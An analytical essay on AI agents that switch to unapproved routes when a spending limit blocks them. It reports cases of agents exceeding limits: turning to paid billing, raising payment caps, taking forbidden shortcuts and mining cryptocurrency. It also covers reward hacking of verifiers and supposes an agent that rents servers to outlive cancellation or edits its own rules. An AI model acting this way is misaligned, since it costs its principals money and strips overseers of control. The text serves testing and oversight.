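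Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a principal would have to supply to make a goal safe for a very capable agent. They accept that a designer can usually patch a failure after finding it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. For a coding agent, they suggest that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe. Their basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. That assumption is too pessimistic for spending, since a company that dislikes unpaid invoices will probably dislike overdrafts too. They also find that if outcomes fall into groups of equal value, the number of groups to cover may still be huge, depending on how often the agent could reach a given group. A spending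 limit may avoid the worst of this problem because the agent can nearly always reach one acceptable outcome, which is to stop and report back.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that repeated correction can work if the principal replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, every step is an improvement until too many attributes matter equally. If the agent may waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. The company with the database learned of the debt from a monthly invoice, and a month is a long interval between corrections when an agent can place an order in seconds.

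### Agents that do not maximise

The table assumes an agent that knows all its options and picks the best. Neth notes that treating AI systems as maximisers is controversial. *Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)* argues that a trained system does not satisfy the objective it was trained on, and that this objective is only a proxy for what its developers wanted. If so, a company couldn't predict its agent's next route from the training objective, even if the developer published it.

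A less reliable agent can be harder to contain than the table suggests. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe chooses at random, with better options more likely. If all options are equally likely to begin with, the chance of choosing one with score g is proportional to eᵏᵍ, where k measures how strongly the agent optimises. If each route's score is its gain on the first dollar, and stopping scores zero, an agent with k = 10 chooses credit about 62% of the time, chooses earning 23% of the time and stops only 2% of the time. After the four patches, it stops 88% of the time and asks for gifts the other 12%, although gifts lose it 20 cents on the dollar. With the same patches and k = 1, it asks for gifts 45% of the time. The company can rely on the shadow price to decide which routes to leave open only if the agent is good at avoiding bad deals.

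Limiting how strongly an agent optimises can still help when its goal is wrong. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of their options instead of always taking the best. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent that optimises even a barely informative proxy can be more useful than one acting without any information, provided it optimises weakly enough. But they prove only that a suitable proxy and optimisation strength exist, and a company would still have to find them.

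An agent that acts from habit, like Arbital's early chess program, is more likely to switch to the route most similar to the blocked one than to the cheapest route.

Other agents may stop at $100 and ask the company what to do, however much another dollar would be worth to the job. In the table's terms, every unapproved detour carries an extra penalty that no shadow price could exceed. An agent like this and one that goes straight to the supplier for credit could value the database equally, so the company can't tell which it has by working out what the next dollar is worth.

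## Testing what an agent does when it reaches its limit

The company can find out which kind of agent it has by letting the agent run out of money on a trial job and watching what it does next. The agent may stop and report that the database is unfinished. It may overspend, for instance by placing the same order twice, because it has lost track of its payments or ignores the limit. Or it may switch routes and get the rest of the data on credit or with money it has earned. An agent that raises its own limit has also switched, since it gets more resources in a way nobody approved.

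Only switching is evidence for the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Overspending can cost a company far more, but it ends when a bank or supplier refuses further payments. An agent that switches responds to the same refusal by looking for a new route. The company can't tell the two apart by the size of the bill. If a job with a $100 limit costs $250, the company has to compare how the agent got its data before it had spent $100 with how it got the rest.

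### A coding session that changed how it paid

The most detailed report of a switch is *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum by a user of Codex, the company's coding agent. The user describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions in July 2026. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit, and each had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete.

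The user reports that one session used up its quota and continued through OpenAI's metered service, which charges for every request. The session had also set up Google's Gemini as a fallback, and Google billed for some of the work. In one day the session sent OpenAI 1,917 requests, which used 62.2 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) and cost about $453. The user can't tell how much Google charged for the session, because the company's own application was using Gemini at the same time.

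The brief's list of prohibitions told the sessions not to use the ChatGPT website, but it didn't mention metered billing, which the user had no plans to use and never thought to forbid. For years the user had worked mainly with another coding agent that always stopped to ask before spending money or found a free way to continue, and had come to expect other agents to do the same.

The OpenAI account also had a $600 spending limit, with alerts at 80% and 100%. The July bill was $812.47. It would have been about $359 without the $453, so that one day's charges took the account over the limit. The user doesn't know why the limit failed to stop the charges, and now treats such limits as alarms. The agent changed routes when it reached the subscription quota, but nothing in the post suggests that it did anything to get around the $600 limit.

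This is one person's unverified account. OpenAI's support staff explained how a Codex session could run up metered charges, but the user reports no finding from them about this session. The order of events is also unclear. The user says the session switched to metered billing after it received a notice about its quota, but the line numbers quoted in the post put that notice at the end of the transcript, thousands of lines after the metered work began. The session may also have hit its quota earlier. If it didn't, it switched before running out, so the quota wasn't the reason.

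Even if the user has the order right, the agent may not have recognised the quota as a boundary. The notice offered two ways to continue, buying more credits or waiting until 25 July. Someone who replied to the post had often seen Codex try another path when one failed, and found this very useful. For example, it would change how it connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The user agreed that the same habit was probably at work, except that none of the ways of connecting to GitHub cost money. This explanation requires only that the agent tended to treat a spent quota like a broken connection, not that it had any particular interest in money.

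The user has since added a rule against paid services to the briefs, with an instruction to record progress and stop at any limit. The post doesn't describe a session that ran out of quota under the new rule, so it shows an agent's first change of route but not what the agent does after that route is forbidden.

### Overspending on the same route

A larger bill from May 2026 had a different cause. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent decided it needed five large servers, although members of the network later estimated a single $5-a-month server would have been enough. It then submitted the same set-up file repeatedly, each time creating another copy of everything in it. The operator noticed about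 a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

As far as anyone has reported, this agent had no spending limit and never ran short of money. It paid Amazon the same way throughout, and a firm limit on the number of servers would probably have stopped it. A budget alert would have come too late because, according to InfoQ, Amazon's billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind the spending. An alert on the creation of each server would have arrived within minutes. This evidence is also second-hand. The software vendor Waxell cautions in a blog post that the story is based on a write-up by a network engineer, Lan Tian, and on the operator's own statements, and that outsiders can't check the underlying records.

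An agent can also overspend when it knows its limit. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model repair faulty programs under several conditions, with 544 runs in each. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens, but nothing enforced it. The agent used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the budget and only slightly less than the 10,088 it used when the prompt mentioned no budget. When the limit was both stated and enforced, the agent used 609 tokens per run and repaired 58% of the programs, compared with 76% when the limit was stated but not enforced. In each condition the agent could only submit another repair, so it had no other route to take.

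Better models aren't necessarily better at judging how much of their budget a task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models in four environments and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well an agent did its tasks and how accurate these judgments were. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs.

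It therefore matters when the agent reports, as well as whether it does. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI* that when a usage limit cuts off an unfinished piece of work, whatever the AI has spent on it is wasted. If the agent warned the company at $60 that $100 wouldn't be enough, the company could still choose between a bigger budget and a smaller database.

### What existing tests measure

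In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 models by giving them small sums of real money to spend on data. The budgets in the published examples are a few cents. Each model did 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and answered 76 research questions using live data. On the payment tasks, the model also had to submit an expense report, which the researchers checked against the sellers' quotes and the actual payments.

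In 27 of the 80 payment tasks, the main challenge was to buy the right data within the budget. The models passed 304 of their 324 attempts at these tasks (94%). The table shows each model's results on these 27 tasks and the number of payment tasks, out of all 80, in which it made at least one payment or budget error.

| Model | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Payment tasks with a money error (of 80) |
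|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 each | 0 each |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 23 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 24 | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 28 |

Most of the money errors had little to do with the size of the budget. Of the 175 failed payment runs, 110 failed mainly because the agent paid twice for the same thing or paid more than the listed price. The researchers' list of main reasons doesn't include going over budget. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task, but it paid all nine times a seller asked it to pay again for data it had already bought.

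The results are less informative about what these agents do when they run short, because many of the budgets probably didn't constrain them. In one published example, two agents with budgets of 2.4 cents had 0.2 and 1.1 cents left at the end. In another, the budget was 6 cents, and the two agents spent 1.2 and 2.25 cents. In a third, both agents spent their whole 3 cents, and one of them still gave a perfect answer. Chen and colleagues don't report how many tasks required more than the budget.

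The budgets also covered only data. On an average research question, Claude Fable 5.2 spent less than a cent on data, while running the model cost $2.20, over 300 times as much. An agent that reasoned longer to make up for missing data would have used more resources, but the extra reasoning would not have counted against its budget. Each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the gateway through which it tested the models.

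In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) used a binding limit. They asked ten models to pay bills that exceeded a daily cap of one cent, and ran each model 20 times. Nine models raised the cap at least once, while the tenth always paid what it could and reported the rest.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to testing whether an agent changes route. They gave ten models seven tasks that a remote assistant might do, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a cloud budget is too small, and the agent can scale down the services, ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline, and a different account has a larger quota than its own.

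Each model did each task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those. The 5.1% figure includes two variants in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the researchers made it impossible to finish by the approved path, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the otherwise identical baseline. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. A test in which the agent can always finish by the approved path will therefore miss much of this behaviour.

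These figures cover all seven tasks, only two of which are about a shortage of credits or quota, and neither of those two offered a way to earn. Each task also had only one shortcut, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would look for another after the first was closed. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called ROME, does report a case of earning. During training, the agent used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for this. The paper mentions no spending limit.

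### A test with several routes

The company needs a test that blocks one route and shows whether the agent tries another. It could base the test on its own database job and run it in a simulation with invented suppliers, lenders and customers, so that the agent can't run up real debts or deceive real people.

The test needs a limit that the agent will reach, so the company should first run the agent several times on a generous budget to see how much it uses. If it typically uses $140 worth of resources, a limit of $100 should leave it short. But usage varies from run to run. Nabi and colleagues based their limits on how many tokens a first attempt used in a separate set of practice tasks. When they stated and enforced the 1,532-token limit, it cut off only 229 of the 544 runs. The company should therefore record whether the agent reached the limit in each run, and not count a run as a success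 if the agent finished the database with money to spare.

The simulation should then offer every route the company is worried about, such as supplier credit, paid work, loans, free trials, gifts and a second agent with its own budget. It also needs a working way for the agent to report back. The routes have to be worth taking, since an agent will ignore a loan that costs more than the data is worth to it, whatever it thinks of the rules. The company can check this by expressly allowing the loan in some runs. If the agent doesn't borrow even then, the company can't treat its failure to borrow in the other runs as evidence that it respects the limit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included two variants in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The shortcut helped with the task in only one of them, so comparing the two separates agents that take a shortcut because it is useful from agents that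 will try anything available.

The company should count every resource the agent obtains, including free ones, which don't appear in card records. This is easy in a simulation, where the company's own software supplies everything the agent receives. The company should also keep tracking each purchase after the job ends. A grant proposal on the funding site Manifund lists scenarios in which an agent technically stays within a price cap but exceeds the real budget, including a $1 trial that later becomes a subscription.

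The company should hide some routes from the people who write the patches. For example, it could leave two of the six routes, say loans and free trials, out of the simulation at first. Its staff then forbid the other four one by one as the agent uses them. Once the agent no longer uses any of the four, the company adds loans and free trials and runs the job again. An agent that has learned to stop at $100 will use neither, while an agent that has only learned to avoid the four forbidden routes will probably use one. The company can use the same runs to test whether a rule that forbids exceeding $100 by any route works better than the list of patches.

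The result could depend on which two routes the company sets aside. A loan is so similar to supplier credit that an agent might read a ban on one as covering the other, and the company would then overestimate how broadly its patches apply. It could repeat the test with different pairs of routes (six routes make 15 possible pairs).

Several comparisons would help rule out other explanations. One is to repeat the job under the same rules with $200. If the agent collects just as many free trials, the limit wasn't the cause. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) describes a similar comparison, with budgets above and below the point where a different tool becomes the right choice. It also includes unanswerable questions, on which an agent does best if it stops spending.

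If a patch, such as a new rule against credit, changes what the agent does, the company should check whether adding an unrelated sentence would have had the same effect. Nabi and colleagues found that when they enforced a limit without mentioning it, adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to the prompt raised the share of repaired programs by 7.2 percentage points. Stating the budget did no better than the unrelated sentence.

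During a long job, the agent may lose the rule. Software that runs agents often replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the pressure to finish, the availability of a forbidden option, and whether the prohibitions remain in view. In the conditions where they don't, a summary keeps the goal and the progress but leaves out the prohibitions. An agent that then buys on credit no longer has the rule, so the purchase isn't a workaround. In the other conditions the agent keeps its whole history, so a difference in behavior could come partly from the summary itself and not only from the missing prohibitions. The company could separate these effects by adding runs in which the summary includes the prohibitions.

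Good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite evidence that models can reason about being tested and may behave differently when they do. They tried to reduce the problem by leaving the temptation out of the prompt and letting it emerge from ordinary documents, deadlines and account settings. The company should likewise let the agent come across the lender in the course of its work, as it might on the real internet, because a loan offer on every page would reveal the test.

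### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent reaches its limit in 20 runs and never switches. If its true rate of switching is p, the chance of n runs in a row without a switch is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes 20 runs without a switch, the 95% upper bound on its switching rate is 13.9%. An agent that switches on one job in eight would still get through 20 runs without a switch about 7% of the time. The one model that never raised its cap in Breckenridge and colleagues' tests also had 20 runs, so its true rate of raising the cap in that situation could be as high as 13.9%.

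| Runs without a switch | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, except when there are very few runs. *Instrumental Choices* ran each combination of model, task and variant three times, so the top row applies to any one of them. The experiment was large enough to compare conditions across all the models, but too small to certify one model on one task.

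One switch in 20 runs raises the upper bound from 13.9% to 21.6%. To establish a bound of 1%, a company would need 473 runs if it allowed for one switch, compared with 299 if it allowed for none. It should decide on the number of runs beforehand, because if it starts again whenever the agent switches, it will eventually get a series without a switch even if the agent hasn't improved.

Only runs in which the limit was binding should count. If that happens in 42% of runs, as in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the company needs about 710 runs to get 299 useful ones. The cost depends mostly on the model. The payment tasks in the *Agent Money Benchmark* cost an average of $1.43 each with Claude Fable 5.2 and 7 cents with GPT-6 Luna, so 710 runs of similar length would cost roughly $1,000 with Fable or $50 with Luna.

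Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many jobs the company runs. At that rate, an agent that reaches its limit on 100 jobs a month has a 63% chance of switching at least once. The company might accept this if switching means starting a free trial, but not if it could mean taking out a loan in the company's name.

Comparisons between conditions also need many runs, because a difference between them can arise by chance. Suppose the agent switches in 3 of 20 runs with a $100 limit and in none of 20 runs with a $200 limit. If the limit made no difference, all three switches would still fall among the $100 runs about 12% of the time. With five switches, that would happen about 2% of the time.

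The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the jobs the agent will do later. Repeating the database job 299 times gives a bound only for the database job. Suppose the agent always switches during one kind of job in ten and never during the others. A company that picks one kind at random has a 90% chance of missing the problem, however many times it repeats that job. If it picks 29 kinds at random and runs each once, that chance falls below 5%. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, or the company adds another patch, the count starts again because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

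## Patching route by route, and whether the patches ever end

After each patch, the next run may reveal another route that needs one. The patching ends only if it reaches convergence, the state in which no forbidden route is worthwhile for the agent. Some forbidden routes may still be open at that point, as long as the agent would lose more than it gained by taking them.

### A fixed set of routes

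Suppose the agent has N worthwhile routes and no new ones ever appear, even as a result of patching. If each patch completely and permanently closes a route, the company needs at most N patches. It may need fewer, because one patch can cover several routes and an agent might learn a general rule from a few examples.

Incomplete patches mean the company needs more of them, but not endlessly many. If each patch has a 75% chance of closing a route completely, and the company keeps patching until the route is closed, each route takes an average of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, patches. Six routes then take eight patches on average, or 24 if the chance is only 25%. The harder problem is that the company may not know how many routes there are. A rule against thirty-day invoices still allows monthly instalments, so a company that patches one wording at a time has to count every form of credit as a separate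 route.

Most of the evidence on repeated patching comes from training coding agents. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, check each attempt with a program called a verifier, and adjust the model so that it does more of what earned a reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding a copy of the answer on the same computer. Like a card limit, a verifier measures only part of what people want. But developers can close one exploit at a time and see what the model does next, in an environment that changes only when they change it.

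*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early training run, models exploited leaked answers in 12.33% of their attempts at a set of programming tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified. They also fixed a grader whose excessive leniency about invalid commands had contributed to repeated collapses in reward on other tasks. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, but a stable reward doesn't prove that no exploits remained.

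In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi claims to have come closer to convergence in removing exploits from the training environments of its language model, MiMo. The developers had an agent search the environments for exploits. It found many that they had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up procedures had missed. They continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of the environments.

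This proves more when the searcher is better, as Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found when they compared several searchers in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. In their method, one language model (the hacker) tries to pass a verifier without doing the task, and another (the fixer) patches the verifier. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the patch is kept only if the solver passes. The process ends when the hacker fails three times in one round.

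They ran the method on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics chips. In the simplest version, the hacker couldn't see the verifier's code. In the full version it could, and they shared patches across tasks. The table shows how the patched verifier for one task held up against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the attacks followed publicly reported exploits, and the others started without hints.

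| Verifier | Attacks with hints that worked | Attacks without hints that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Full version, round 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Full version, round 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Full version, round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Full version, final round | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Simplest version, finished after round 2 | 52% | 20% | 98% |

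The simplest version finished after two rounds, when its hacker found no more attacks, although 52% of the attacks with hints still worked. Its patches made no measurable difference against another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose attacks without hints worked 61% of the time both before and after patching. MiMo's developers also stopped when their searcher found nothing more, so a better searcher might have kept them patching for longer.

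In the full version, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, some of which only shared patches between tasks. The 0% in the table shows only that the old attacks had stopped working, because Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. A model that attacked the final version afresh might still succeed.

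Attacks succeeded again at round five because Zhong and colleagues had relaxed a patch. The fixer had blocked a standard programming method that honest solutions rely on, and nobody noticed because the solution used as a check didn't need that method. When Zhong and colleagues later relaxed the strictest patches, the share of Gemini's honest solutions that the round-five verifier accepted rose from zero to 98%, but 61% of the attacks without hints also succeeded again. By round eight, other patches stopped those attacks even without the strict ones.

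Patching achieved less on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell only from 50% to 39% for attacks with hints, and from 39% to 17% for attacks without them. The hints came from exploits that people had devised, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of these exploits needed creative leaps that the models in the loop missed.

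### Patches that miss how a route works

New exploits can keep turning up for a long time even when the environment never changes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in simulated institutions such as airline ticketing, credit cards and drug patents. The model wrote a plan in ordinary language, and a second model worked out the consequences and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch for it. In the next round, the model saw the patches and earned nothing for a plan that broke one.

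In five of these environments, they extended training from 10 rounds to 100, and loopholes kept accumulating until the end. They conclude that the process "does not converge to stability". The simulator stayed frozen, so new opportunities can't be the reason. They attribute the result to many patches addressing the wording of a plan rather than the way it worked. In the credit card and drug patent environments, the model kept the same exploit and reworded it to fit the patches.

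The number of loopholes probably overstates the danger. Most environments reached their highest scores early, and the later plans often scored low. The training also rewarded any well-formed plan that obeyed the patches, even if it scored no better than earlier ones, which encouraged the model to keep producing plans. An agent that could stop and report back, and that counted trouble against a plan, might have given up long before round 100. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of real economic damage.

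They also raised the scoring penalties by up to 20 times. This delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still rediscovered most of the loopholes that regulators had closed in the real versions of these rules.

A patch is more likely to last if it prohibits what the agent gained. The company's agent got to use data before anyone had paid for it, so a rule against receiving anything before payment would cover invoices, instalments and end-of-month billing. But it would also stop the agent from using a hosting provider that bills in arrears, which the company might want to allow.

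The company can check for both problems before it relies on a patch. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a repair only if the correct solution still passes and the exploit now fails. It runs each new test on the exploit it targets rather than relying only on a language model's opinion that the test blocks it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), a reviewer rejects patches that weaken existing safeguards or change what counts as finishing the task. The system replays earlier honest solutions, and then a solver attempts the task from the beginning without hints.

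Old exploits also need retesting, because a later change can reopen them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a detector that learns to recognise exploits while another model learns to produce them. The system stores past exploits and keeps training the detector on them, so that it still recognises old ones as it learns new ones. The equivalent for the company would be to record every route the agent has used and retest them all after each patch or model change.

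### New routes every month

Outside a closed environment, sellers offer new terms and developers release more capable models, so new routes keep appearing. Suppose g worthwhile routes appear each month, and the company closes each open route at a rate of p per month. The number of open routes, n, then changes at the rate

dn/dt = g − pn

and settles where the two terms balance, at n = g/p. If g = 2 and p = 0.5, four routes stay open for good. They aren't always the same four, since in a typical month the company closes two and two more appear. Each route stays open for 1/p months on average, which here is two months, and two arrivals a month multiplied by two months gives four. Queueing theorists know this relation as Little's law.

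A company that starts with 12 open routes would make fast progress at first. After t months it has 4 + 8e^(−0.5t) routes open, which is about 8.9 after one month, 5.8 after three and 4.4 after six. The number levels off near four, although the early decline might suggest that it will reach zero. If routes appear and close at random and independently of one another, the number will vary around four and will be zero only e⁻⁴ of the time, which is 1.8%, or about a week per year.

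Faster patching lowers the number of open routes but can't keep it at zero while new ones arrive. The two months might consist of two weeks before the agent first uses a route, four more before the invoice arrives and another two to write the patch. Halving the time it takes to write the patch would only reduce the average number of open routes from four to 3.5. If the company instead searched for new routes in a simulation and closed each one within two weeks after it appeared, only one would be open on average.

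Sharing patches also helps. In the KernelBench experiment, the final verifier for the task in the table contained contributions from 13 other tasks and none from its own. A company with several agents could apply a patch from one agent's job to all the others.

The formula can understate the number of open routes, because it assumes the company closes more routes when more are open. If its staff can write only one patch a month and two new routes appear each month, the number of open routes grows by one every month without limit. New models can also bring many routes at once. Zhong and colleagues observe that new exploits surface with every model generation, so a company that had settled at four open routes might have fourteen on the day it upgrades its agent.

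### Patches that open routes

A patch can create a new route, often through an exception. Suppose the company bans loans but doesn't want jobs to stall, so it lets the agent use money left over from other jobs. The agent now has a reason to ask for more than it needs on every small job and save the rest for a large one.

If each patch opens r new routes on average, then closing six routes opens 6r more, closing those opens 6r², and so on. When r is below 1, the total number of patches is 6/(1 − r), or 12 when r = 0.5. If new routes also keep arriving from outside, the number that stay open rises from g/p to g/(p(1 − r)), so with r = 0.5, four open routes become eight. If r is 1, patching doesn't reduce the number of open routes on average, and if r is above 1, each patch increases it on average.

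The best-known case of patches that created loopholes is the naval wargame for which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets. Lenat built it at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, and described it in two 1983 papers. *EURISKO* explains that each player in the tournament had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of futuristic ships. Over a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and constraints. Eurisko altered its designs, simulated battles between them and drew general lessons from the winners.

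Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko brought 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It also had one tiny ship too agile for the enemy to hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again. Eurisko won the tournament. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that most opponents surrendered within minutes and Lenat had never played the game before.

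The organisers responded with several patches for 1982. They banned repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless, and they outlawed fighters that could fly themselves into battle without a carrier. They also slowed the exchange of damaged ships for fuel tenders, which made it useful for a damaged ship to sink itself. Lenat judged in *Nature of Heuristics II* that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, which would put r above 1.

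Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, made up mostly of fast ships without armour. Many of its old designs had become illegal or useless, but most of its general lessons about the game still applied, including that the best design was usually close to an extreme but not at it. The organisers' bans on particular fleets had left the program's method for finding good ones intact. For 1983 the organisers planned further changes, including a ban on fuel tanks that a ship could drop in flight, and Lenat expected to have to redesign the fleet completely.

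This evidence for r above 1 is thin. Lenat gives only one example of a new loophole and no count of the loopholes that the rules created or removed. He also helped with the search by going through the night's results each morning, removing the program's rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He later credited the 1981 win 60% to himself and 40% to the program. The organisers also had to keep the game playable, so they adjusted how ships interact, whereas a company that only withdraws permissions has fewer ways to create a loophole by accident.

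The self-sinking ship also shows that it matters how one counts routes. Players may always have been able to fire on their own ships, but they had no reason to while a damaged ship could swap places with another. If so, the organisers only made an existing tactic worth using. A ban on credit can likewise make paid work worth using when it was available all along, and a company that counts only the routes its agent uses will record it as a new route.

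### Estimating the routes nobody has seen

The company can use its recorded incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will use a new route. Under the Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the estimate is the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If 40 incidents used 12 routes, and six of those routes appeared only once, the chance is about 6/40, or 15%.

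This works because each incident can be set aside in turn and compared with the other 39. Six of the 40 used a route that none of the others did, so they would have come as a surprise. If the next incident resembles the others, it has about a 6 in 40 chance of using a new route.

An estimate from 40 incidents is rough. If two of the routes appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range from about zero to 30%. The rule also doesn't show how many routes remain unseen or how much harm they could do. The same 15% could come from one fairly common route or from dozens of rare ones.

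The rule also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix of routes as the previous 40, but patches change that mix. Suppose the four most common routes account for 30 of the 40 incidents, or 75%, and the company closes them completely. If the agent then uses the remaining routes in the same proportions as before, unseen routes account for 15 out of every 25 incidents, or 60%. Once the company has closed all 12 known routes, every further incident must involve a new one.

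The patches may still reduce the number of incidents. If the 40 incidents came from 200 jobs, the agent left its approved route on 20% of jobs and used a new route on about 3%. After the company closes all 12 known routes, the agent will use a new route on about 3% of jobs if it stops whenever it meets a patch, and on 20% if it always keeps looking until it finds one. The old incidents can't show which of these the agent will do, so the company needs to test it with the patches in place.

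The company should apply the rule only to incidents from a period in which it added no patches. If it closes a route after the first use, that route appears only once in the record, however often the agent would have used it again. A simulation is a good source of data because the company can leave every route open until it has recorded enough incidents.

### Harm before the last patch

Even if the patches would eventually end, the agent may do too much damage before they do. Suppose the agent has 12 routes, and the first use of each has a 5% chance of causing harm that the company can't undo. If the company learns of each route only when the agent uses it, the chance of at least one such harm before the last patch is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The company can easily cancel an unwanted free trial, but if the agent has sold confidential data to pay for computing power, a new rule against selling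 data won't get it back.

*MiMo-V2.6* and Zhong and colleagues describe avoiding much of this risk by finding exploits in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they do little harm, and patching them before anyone relies on the system. The company's simulation could serve the same purpose. It won't find every route, but when it does find one, the result is a failed test rather than a real debt.

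Patching also depends on the company still being able to change what the agent does, and some routes weaken that ability. An agent that has used its earnings to rent a server in its own name may be able to keep running after the company cancels its card, and an agent that can edit the file containing its spending rules can undo a patch. Even if one more patch would have been enough, the company can no longer enforce it.

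### When to stop patching and change method

If a route could lead to harm the company can't undo, or could let the agent resist correction, the company shouldn't wait for an incident to show where a patch is needed. It should use another method from the start, such as a list of permitted sources.

For less serious routes, it can compare costs. Suppose each breach costs $150, including the staff time to write a patch, and having a person approve every new source costs $200 a month. If four routes remain and no more will appear, closing them costs $600 once, the same as three months of approvals. If two new routes appear every month, patching costs $300 a month indefinitely, and approval is cheaper.

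The company can tell these situations apart by recording when each route first appears. New routes become rarer if the set is fixed, for instance seven in the first quarter, three in the second and one in the third, while in a growing set the numbers level off, for instance at seven, six and six. The comparison is fair only if the agent reached its limit about equally often each quarter. A reasonable rule is to change method when the number of new routes has not fallen noticeably for two quarters in a row. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so a single quarter could mislead.

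A company that thinks it has reached convergence should test that belief with a searcher that is at least as capable as the agent and knows more about the rules. On one KernelBench task, hackers with read access to the verifier twice found an exploit that 49 attempts without access had missed. If such a searcher finds nothing in enough runs to meet the company's standard (299 for a 1% bound on its success rate), the company can stop patching until the model or the market changes.

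A company sometimes has reason to change method sooner. If the agent gets around two successive patches and gains the same thing each time, the company is probably patching the wording, and a third patch of the same kind is unlikely to work. Patches that begin to block useful work are another warning sign. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted fell from 76% to 65% as the patches accumulated, although a solver had approved each patch.

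No patch will help if the company's records look the same whether or not the agent broke the rule. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to erase data beyond recovery. Inside the test environment, this leaves the same visible traces as ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that the task needed a different environment rather than a better verifier. Similarly, a rule about card payments can't stop an agent from using free accounts, because they involve no card payment.

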